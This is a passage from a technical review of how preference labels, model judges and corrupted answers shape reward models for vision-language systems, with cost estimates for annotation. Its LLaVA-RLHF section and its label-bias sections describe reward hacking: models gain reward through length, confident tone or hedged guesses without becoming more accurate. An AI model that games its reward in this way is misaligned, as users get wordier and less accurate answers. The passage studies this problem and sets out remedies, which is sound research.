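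If the winning responses in these pairs are long and confident in tone, the reward model can learn to score length and confidence highly. Reinforcement learning then teaches the vision-language model to write long, confident responses.

Xu and colleagues tested label flips that depend on the responses. They used a simple model to choose which labels to reverse, based on features such as length, then trained a small language model by DPO. On UltraFeedback, a text dataset, the language model's accuracy at picking the better response fell from 68.2% without added flips to 58.6% with 20% flipped and 51.9% with 40%, barely better than guessing.

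Accuracy can also understate the damage. On another dataset, HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. Win rates on UltraFeedback were erratic, falling to 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped and rising to 64.4% with 40%, so any single figure is weak evidence.

Xu and colleagues also built a method that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, and it kept accuracy on UltraFeedback at 70.8% even when 40% of the labels were flipped. However, it estimated those rates from response length, one of the features that had determined the flips. Annotators looking at pictures may make mistakes for reasons that response length does not indicate, such as a small object or a crowded scene.

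A guideline can cause systematic error even when annotators follow it perfectly. Suppose the rule never counts a hedged claim as an error and tells annotators to choose the more informative response when neither has an error. They compare response B with a longer version that adds "The man is possibly a doctor, and the street may be in Paris." Neither version contains an error under the rule, so annotators choose the longer one. If 90% do so, the reward gap is 2.20 in favour of the version with the guesses. The reward model can learn that adding guesses marked "possibly" raises the score, and the vision-language model can learn to add more of them. Agreement between annotators would be high despite the problem, and fixing it would require a new rule and fresh labels for the affected pairs.

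When a rule is unclear, what the model learns depends on which annotators label the most pairs. Suppose half the annotators accept "the man is a doctor" as useful detail and half reject it as unsupported. If both halves label the same number of pairs that differ only in that claim, the labels split evenly and the reward model learns no preference. If the lenient half work faster and label 70% of the pairs, the reward gap becomes 0.85 in favour of the claim. How often the trained model guesses people's jobs would then depend on how fast each group of annotators works.

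### Labels that a model can predict without the picture

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels if the better responses share some pattern in their wording. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for such patterns in three image datasets, including the human corrections from RLHF-V, by training reward models with and without the images.

A reward model trained and tested without images picked the preferred response in RLHF-V 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% with images. This weakens the case for corrections as a clean signal of accuracy, since the model could identify most of the corrected responses from the text alone. Length explains part of this, because the preferred response was longer in 67.8% of the pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, accuracy without images fell only slightly.

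Such patterns don't carry over to other data. The reward models given images averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. One was trained on POVID, whose rejected responses are good answers with hallucinations added. The hallucinations often included details the question hadn't asked for, so the model could learn to reject extra description whether or not it was true. On one of the other datasets, it scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and concluded that size was not the decisive factor.

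Their remedy is to train a second reward model without pictures and use its loss to weight each pair:

weight = loss without picture / (loss with picture + loss without picture)

Suppose the model that sees the images scores both responses equally. The pair's training weight is 0.15 if the text-only model ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, and 0.75 if it ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the wording alone does not reveal the better response. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

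The difference also affected the answers that users would see. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question with a vision-language model and kept the one with the highest reward. On MM-Vet, a general benchmark, the model scored 43.4 without this selection. Selecting answers with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted one raised it to 44.5.

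A team can check its own labels with the same comparison. If a reward model without pictures predicts the labels almost as well as one with pictures, the team should find out which words or formats make them predictable before buying more.

### Reward hacking in LLaVA-RLHF

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores from a reward model without giving answers that people judge to be better. Sun and colleagues encountered this in 2023. They found that their reward model missed hallucinations, that models trained with reinforcement learning often became wordier, and that the longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

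Sun and colleagues attribute the missed hallucinations to how poorly the model they built the reward model from already matched text to images. They don't show that annotators' mistakes contributed, so the case illustrates what a biased reward does but doesn't prove where the bias came from. One standard response is to collect new human preferences on the model's latest answers. They decided against this because it was costly and might not make the reward model any better at spotting errors in images.

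Their first remedy was to give the reward model written facts about each image, both when it learned from the preferences and when it scored new responses. These facts were five human-written captions for general questions about COCO photographs, and three written explanations of the answer for multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA. The reward model could then compare a claim about a dog with captions that mention no dog, but even five captions might omit the number of apples in a basket.

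The second remedy was a penalty for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The third was a penalty on length, measured in tokens. This discourages wordiness directly, but it penalizes a useful extra sentence as much as an invented one.

The results below are for the smaller version of LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-Bench scores answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability.

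| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, smaller reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, larger reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, larger reward model and remedies | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Without the remedies, reinforcement learning improved the LLaVA-Bench score considerably but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model earning higher rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They also note that automated graders may favour wordy answers, so some of the LLaVA-Bench gain could come from length.

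The remedies raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. The experiment tested them together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. The final model still hallucinated about as often as the model that had only supervised training, so the remedies seem to have made the answers more useful without reducing errors.

### When different labels give the same preference

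Annotators who count different numbers of errors in one response can still agree that the other is better. A strict annotator may also mark down both responses by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. A disagreement reverses the preference only if it changes that order on the criterion that decides the pair. This is most likely when the two responses are close.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, although they used only text and their annotators were models. Four models answered questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using retrieved passages that sometimes lacked the answer. A model judge labelled the 2,400 responses, and a fixed order of criteria turned the labels into preferences. The first criterion was whether a response attempted an answer when the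 passages contained one and declined when they didn't, followed by faithfulness to the passages, then correctness and completeness. Three other model judges then labelled the same responses.

The judges' raw agreement on faithfulness was 84.3%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379 because they had labelled 86% of the attempted answers fully supported, which put the agreement expected by chance at 74.7%. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the 1,220 preferences from the other judges' labels, 91.7% still kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. The remaining 7% presumably became ties.

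This result is less reassuring for factual accuracy than it looks. The first criterion, whether a response attempted an answer, decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs, and the judges almost never disagreed about it. Faithfulness decided only 169. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8% of the preferences based on the first criterion survived. If that figure refers to the 957 pairs, they account for about 955 of the 1,119 surviving preferences, and the survival rate for the other 263 pairs was 62% (164 pairs). To find out whether disagreements about accuracy matter, a team should calculate the survival rate only for pairs that accuracy decided.

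Stable preferences can still contain a shortcut, such as response length. When the passages held the answer, preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and rejected refusals 11. When the passages lacked it, preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and rejected answers 104. Training on these pairs raised one model's accuracy, that of Ministral-8B, from 59.3% to 61.9%. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy after training rose to 81.8%. They seem to have rewritten the test pairs in the same way, which may account for some of the gain.

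## What the labels cost, and how far models can supply them

Extra annotators, adjudication and relabelling can all reduce the harm from inconsistent labels, but each takes more of somebody's time. The cost of a round of annotation is roughly:

total cost = items × annotators per item × hours per judgement × hourly rate + training + review + fees

cost per usable item = total cost / number of items kept

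An item is whatever one annotator judges in one go, such as a preference pair or a set of four responses to rank.

Sun and colleagues collected their 10,000 preferences for $3,000, or $0.30 each. At $15 an hour, that pays for 72 seconds of an annotator's time, or six or seven seconds per claim if the annotator checks all eleven claims in the invented pair.

For SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues paid about €15 an hour for roughly 60,000 judgements, three for each of 20,000 answers. If each judgement took two minutes, the work would take 2,000 hours and cost €30,000, or €1.50 per answer.

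Specialists cost far more. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour to experts recruited through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and had three experts judge each response. If each judgement took five minutes, the three judgements would cost $62.50. Only 60% of the knowledge and mathematics samples passed this check, so each usable sample would cost about $104.

### Pay, time and discarded work

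Several projects from 2025 and 2026 report annotator pay or prices, but most of them annotated text. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching with images and text, employed university annotators to label questions in their own subjects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected text-only preference pairs. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) had students annotate narratives in documents. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label TikTok comments for hate speech.

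| Project | Work | Reported pay, price or time |
|---|---|---|
| *MRMR* | Questions with images | $7 an hour before a quality adjustment; 10 minutes to annotate, 4 to validate |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Text preference pairs | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair; 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| *From Variance to Invariance* | Narratives in text | €18.30 an hour; 4 or 10 minutes per document, depending on the task |
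| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech in comments | £9 an hour; $0.083 per label, including fees |

The €18.30 hourly rate is an estimate, because each student received a fixed €912.60 for work that the researchers expected to take about 50 hours. If the documents expected to take four minutes each had taken six, the rate would have fallen to €13.80, close to the university's lowest standard rate for student assistants. A team that pays by the item should therefore time the work in a pilot before setting the price.

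Fees and preparation can cost almost as much as the labelling. For the TikTok comments, the researchers paid annotators £72 for a test and a pilot and £162 for the main round. The recruitment platform, Prolific, charged another £77.92, so the main round made up 52% of the total.

Discarding labels can double the price of the usable ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only some workers' labels, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students, at $68.75, were cheaper per usable example.

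The ranking changes again if the price is per correct label, at $59.82 for the crowdworkers and $85.13 for the students. But this price counts correct labels from workers whose answers the researchers threw away. A team buying new labels doesn't know which are correct, so the price per usable example is the better guide.

### One budget, and what a ranking contains

Zhang and colleagues report that annotators needed over 8 minutes for each long image question in MM-RLHF. "Long" means that GPT-4o's answer exceeded 128 characters, a limit that response A would easily pass. The dataset has 9,575 of these questions:

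9,575 × 8 / 60 = 1,277 hours

With one annotator per question, this would cost about $19,000 at $15 an hour or $319,000 at $250 an hour. With three, it would cost about $57,000 or $958,000 at those rates.

These figures are minimums because they leave out the dataset's other 20,422 questions, the eight experts who reviewed the work, and the labels that annotators had to redo. The 1,277 hours come to about 26 for each of the 50 annotators, but the project lasted two months. If everyone had worked full time, the total would have been around 17,000 hours, or $255,000 at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues don't say that the annotators worked full time, but a budget based only on minutes per question could be far too low.

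At $15 an hour, an 8-minute question costs $2. Ranking four responses without ties yields six preference pairs at $0.33 each, about the same price as a pair in LLaVA-RLHF. But MM-RLHF has only about four pairs per question, because tied responses yield no pair and each video question had only three responses.

The six pairs depend on each other. Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways, whereas six independent choices would have 64 possible outcomes. If an annotator overlooks a serious error in the worst response and ranks it first, that one mistake makes three of the six pairs wrong.

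A team that reports 120,000 pairs may therefore have far less evidence than 120,000 independent pairs would provide. It should keep all the pairs from one question together when it divides data into training and test sets, or the test will include images and responses from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' test set has a stricter measure for such groups. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) explains that a reward model gets credit under this measure only if it ranks every pair for a prompt correctly.

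### What repeat labels buy

Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently. The probability that at least two of three are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

For 1,000 items, using three annotators per item instead of one triples the labelling cost and reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 104. Using five would reduce it to 58, at five times the cost of one. Adding annotators doesn't help with errors that most annotators miss.

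A team can get the same majority more cheaply by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. Under these assumptions, two annotators disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items, so each item needs an average of 2.32 judgements instead of 3, a saving of 23%. The labels are still right 89.6% of the time.

For training data, money may be better spent on labelling new items than on repeating labels. Suppose careful annotators lean slightly towards one kind of response. If each label has a probability p of being right, random mistakes shrink that lean to 2p − 1 times its original size, and the number of items needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)². With single labels, p is 0.8 and the factor is 2.8. With a majority of three, the factor is 1.6, but each item takes three judgements, so the number of judgements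 grows by a factor of 4.8. Single labels are therefore cheaper here, provided that mistakes are random and the team has plenty of images.

Repeat labels matter more in a test set than in training data, because a wrong test label penalises a model for a correct answer. A team still needs some repeats in its training data to measure agreement between annotators. Labelling one item in ten three times instead of once would add 20% to the number of judgements.

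### Model judges with a written rubric

A model judge can do the same work for much less money. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced VLFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could take images. For each of about 80,000 prompts, four models wrote responses, and GPT-4V scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The researchers averaged the three scores, compared the four responses in pairs and dropped ties, which left up to six pairs per prompt.

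A later version of *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of labelling a set of four responses at $0.004. At that rate, the full set of 82,400 prompts would have cost about $330. The paper lists LLaVA-RLHF at $0.50 per preference, though LLaVA-RLHF itself reports $0.30. Even the lower figure for one preference is 75 times the *VLFeedback* price for a set of four responses. Text labels show a similar gap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, compared with 8.3 cents for a human label.

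The faithfulness rubric has the same kinds of gaps as guidelines for human annotators. Level 2 is for responses with "some inaccuracies or minor deviations", and level 3 is for moderately faithful ones that "may have subtle inaccuracies". A response whose only error is the extra apple could fit either level. Under the rubric, GPT-4V must flag "ungrounded statements", but there is no rule on hedges or on how strong an inference must be, so the results for the doctor and Paris examples depend on how GPT-4V interprets the rubric.

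Averaging can also rank a less accurate response higher. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, while response B scores 2, 5 and 5. A's average is 4.33 and B's is 4, so A becomes the preferred response. A team that puts accuracy first should therefore keep the separate scores.

Scoring helpfulness and faithfulness separately may not fully separate the two qualities, because GPT-4V's scores for them had similar distributions. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V gave higher faithfulness scores to responses that seemed helpful. To save money, they had it score all three qualities for all four responses in one request, which may have made the problem worse. GPT-4V also gave its own responses 4.59 for faithfulness, against 3.63 for the next best model. It may have been the best model, but Li and colleagues warn that it could favour its own style and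 more detailed answers.

They tested whether the judge's labels reflected more than such habits. They ran DPO on Qwen-VL-Chat three separate times, once always preferring the longest response, once always preferring GPT-4V's response, and once using the judge's scores. The original model scored 1,439.1 on the perception part of MME. Its score fell to 1,333.5 with the length rule and 1,210.0 with the GPT-4V rule, but rose to 1,539.6 with the judge's scores. The judge's labels were therefore more useful than a preference for length or for one model.

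In 2023, human annotators agreed with GPT-4V on 83.1% of 100 comparisons. In the later study, which used 200 comparisons, the agreement rate was 76%, the same as between two people. The second figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the annotators judged overall quality, so the match doesn't show that GPT-4V was as good as people at finding factual errors. Li and colleagues mention disagreements in which GPT-4V had misjudged what was in the image.

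### How well judges perform in 2026

Yasunaga and colleagues tested models as judges on Multimodal RewardBench. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as available in December 2024, chose the right response 72% of the time. That figure includes 1,200 short-answer questions, on which they scored about 86% and 87%. The part of the benchmark closest to the work described here asks which of two long responses is correct. The best score on that part was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

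By March 2026, *Rationale Matters* (2026) had reported a score of 85.6% for a judge trained to write its own rubric before deciding. R1-Reward, an earlier trained judge, scored 82.2%, and the closed commercial models in the comparison scored 13 to 15 points below the new judge.

The rise from 72% probably compares scores on slightly different sets of pairs. The public version of the benchmark has 4,711 pairs instead of 5,211 because the licence for 500 pairs about hateful memes did not allow Yasunaga and colleagues to release them. Models did badly on those pairs, and without them Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores would average 73%.

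In the other safety pairs, the preferred answer is always "unclear", so *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) leaves them out. A judge that learned to choose "unclear" every time would gain 2.5 points overall compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, changes in the test don't explain most of the improvement, so judges have clearly got better, but the overall score does not show how much better they are at checking long descriptions.

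VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 preference pairs, has a separate part on hallucination.

| Judge | Right on hallucination pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | *Learning What Matters* (2026) |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5% | *Learning What Matters* |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% | *Learning What Matters* |
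| Judge that writes its own rubric | 93.1% | *Rationale Matters* |

GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance, which is possible because the benchmark uses cases chosen to be hard even for strong models. MM-RLHF-Reward, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their human labels, did no better than chance. Careful human labels therefore do not guarantee a reward model that can detect hallucinations in other people's data.

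The 93.1% is impressive, but the same judge scored 75.2% on the benchmark as a whole. Some of the benchmark's labels came from AI models rather than people, so a high score could partly reflect tendencies the judge shares with those models.

Model judges no longer have to be large to be good. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time and reports the best result on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of every commercial model it was compared with. Asking the judge to ground its verdict in the image improved accuracy even without training. A team can try this with any model judge by having it describe the relevant part of the image before giving a verdict.

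These results predate the autumn's strongest general models. *RealityBench* (2026) tested two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on documenting people's physical work. In judging acceptability, it found no detectable difference between the strongest models and a single human rater. This is a narrower task than comparing two long descriptions, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But the result is a reason not to rely on 2025 scores when deciding whether to use a model as a judge.

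Benchmark scores also don't show why a judge chose a response. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) argues that earlier work has not critically examined how reliable these judges are, and its subtitle calls the problem "informativeness bias". In the invented pair, a judge with this bias might choose A for its details without checking them. As with reward models, a team can test for this by removing the image from some pairs and seeing whether the judge's choices change.

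A team can best test a model judge on a sample of the project's own pairs. If people carefully label 500 pairs and the judge is right on 80% of them, the margin of error on that accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. Having three annotators label each pair at $2 a judgement would cost $3,000. The team should show the judge each pair in both orders, since some judges favour whichever response comes first, and should calculate accuracy separately for contradicted and unsupported claims.

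### One reading of an unclear rule

SHEEP shows that real errors can be harder to label than planted ones. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 label each answer with one of the five error types or as having no error. It correctly labeled 66% of the human-written errors, but only 46% to 57% of model outputs, depending on which model wrote them.

The scoring was lenient because a label counted as correct if it matched any one of the three annotators' labels. If the annotators chose invention, mischaracterization and no error, a random guess among the six possible labels would be right half the time. Gemma 3's accuracy would be the same or lower if its labels had to match the majority.

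Gemma 3 is small and old by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best judges can do. The instructions may also have lowered its accuracy, since its prompt opens with the narrow definition of hallucination and the annotators' guideline uses the wider one. If Gemma 3 followed the narrow definition strictly, it would accept "the man is a doctor" where annotators would mark it as a hallucination, and this would count as an error by the judge even though it had followed its instructions.

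Planted errors can still help a team choose between judges. Mickus and colleagues tested ten models as judges in four languages and found that their scores on human-written and model-written answers had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.92, depending on which model had written the answers. A judge that does well on planted errors will therefore tend to do well on real ones, though its accuracy will probably be higher on the planted ones.

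Gaps in a guideline can be harder to notice when a model judge applies it than when people do. Suppose the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs differ only in whether they claim that a man in a white coat is a doctor, and the guideline has no rule on jobs. If half the annotators accept the claim, the team will see from the low agreement that a rule is missing. A model judge may accept the claim every time, so its labels will be consistent and won't reveal the gap. The reward model will then learn a strong preference for guessing people's jobs, which nobody on the team chose.

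Running the judge three times and taking the majority will not help, because the judge will usually apply the rule the same way each time. Using several different models may not help much either. In *RealityBench*, a majority vote of all the models cost $322 and did no better than the best single model, probably in part because models often make the same mistakes.

The judge's consistency becomes an advantage once the team has settled the rule. If the team decides that a white coat is not enough evidence, it can add this to the prompt and relabel everything. Relabelling 10,000 sets of four responses would cost $40 at VLFeedback's price, compared with $20,000 for people paid $15 an hour who take 8 minutes per set. The team can also find unclear rules by running the judge once with "contradicted by the image" and once with "not supported by the image", then having people look at the pairs whose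 labels changed.

### Deliberately corrupted answers

Another way to avoid paying annotators is to start with a good answer and add errors to a copy of it. The original becomes the preferred response and the corrupted copy becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them. A model can insert the errors, as GPT-4V did for the POVID dataset.

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, developed a method that needs no second model to write the errors. It hides most of the image from the model in training, which then has to guess. The method, called Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), works as follows:

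1. Take an existing answer and split each sentence at a random point.
2. Hide about 99% of the pieces of image information that the language model receives.
3. Have the model finish each sentence from the split.
4. Compare the new answer with the original, using a program that measures similarity of meaning, and try again if they are too close.

In one example, the original answer gives a parking meter as the main subject of a photograph. When most of the image is hidden, the model completes the sentence with "a fire hydrant" instead. Such errors resemble those a model makes when it relies on what is common in text rather than on the picture.

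The method does not check that the new ending is false. If a picture shows a man beside a bicycle outside a shop, the original might say "A man is standing beside a bicycle" and the model might complete it as "A man is standing outside a shop". The new sentence is true, but it becomes the rejected response. The similarity check may also discard useful errors as too similar to the original, because changing "two apples" to "three apples" barely alters the overall meaning of a long description. If the original answer contains an error, training will still treat it as the preferred response.

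Amirloo and colleagues trained the same model, LLaVA 1.6, on several kinds of preference data. The hallucination score comes from a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grading model can see the image, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | Hallucination score | LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness) | Objects recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 81 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 examples | 3.00 | 83 | 68.0% |
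| VLFeedback, all 80,000 | 2.99 | 91 | 66.7% |
| VLFeedback answers corrupted by GPT-4V, 5,000 | 3.01 | 89 | 70.1% |
| VLFeedback answers corrupted by BDHS, 5,000 | 2.87 | 87 | 72.4% |
| RLHF-V human corrections, 5,000 | 3.35 | 72 | 64.7% |

Training on sixteen times as many of GPT-4V's rankings made the model more helpful but did not improve its hallucination score. Training on 5,000 corrupted answers worked about as well for hallucination as training on all 80,000 ranked examples, and almost as well for helpfulness. Corrupting a good answer therefore seems to be an efficient way to use it.

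Human corrections gave the best hallucination score but made the model less helpful and less likely to mention what was in the picture. They differ from the other data in format and in the prompts used, so the table can't show whether human judgement made the difference. The benchmark has only 96 questions, which makes small gaps unreliable. In a separate test with POVID's prompts, the hallucination score with BDHS was 2.71, slightly below the untrained model's.

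Corrupted answers are most useful for clear errors, such as a wrong object, colour or number, where the original answer has the correct detail. They are less useful for borderline claims. A program can change "a man in a white coat" to "a doctor" and label the new answer as rejected, but someone must first decide that a white coat is not enough evidence of his profession.

### Dividing the work between models and people

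Models can also label the data first, with people checking part of the result. *ACT as Human* (2025) gives a budget for labelling 50,000 small images with one of ten categories. At $0.08 each, human labels would cost $4,000. Having GPT-4o label every image and then criticise its own labels would cost $200, and having people check 10% of the images would add $400, bringing the total to $600.

Preference pairs are harder to judge than those images, so more of the model's labels will be wrong. Suppose it labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong. If people check 1,000 pairs at random, they will correct about 200 labels. Even if the model flagged only pairs it had labeled wrong, checking 1,000 of them would leave a tenth of the dataset wrong. The saving is worthwhile only if the model is fairly accurate or can flag many of its errors.

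SHEEP's preselection shows that the second condition can fail. Gemma 3 flagged many answers in which annotators found no error, and passed many in which they found one. Annotators waste time reviewing the false alarms, but the review catches them. If they review only the flagged answers, nobody will find the errors the model missed.

For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a larger project in which people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs and an automatic process built on that work selected tens of millions more. Adding 12 million pairs without any such selection brought almost no improvement. The paper reports that human effort produced most of the gains, but also that the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both can be true if the automatic stage depended on the human labels, but they don't show how much human work would have been enough.

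Labels can also depend on what annotators see first. In *MRMR*, annotators saw an AI-written explanation alongside each question, with a warning that the explanation might be wrong. This can save time on difficult subjects, but an annotator who has just read that the basket holds three apples may count less carefully. Agreement between annotators would then rise because they had all read the same explanation.

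A team can guard against both problems by having annotators label a random sample, including both pairs the model passed and pairs it flagged, before they see any model output. If 5% of the passed pairs contain an error the model missed, a sample of 400 passed pairs should include about 20 of them. That is enough to roughly estimate the miss rate and start to see which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. Annotators can then focus on those claims, such as small counts or jobs inferred from clothes, and leave the rest to the model.
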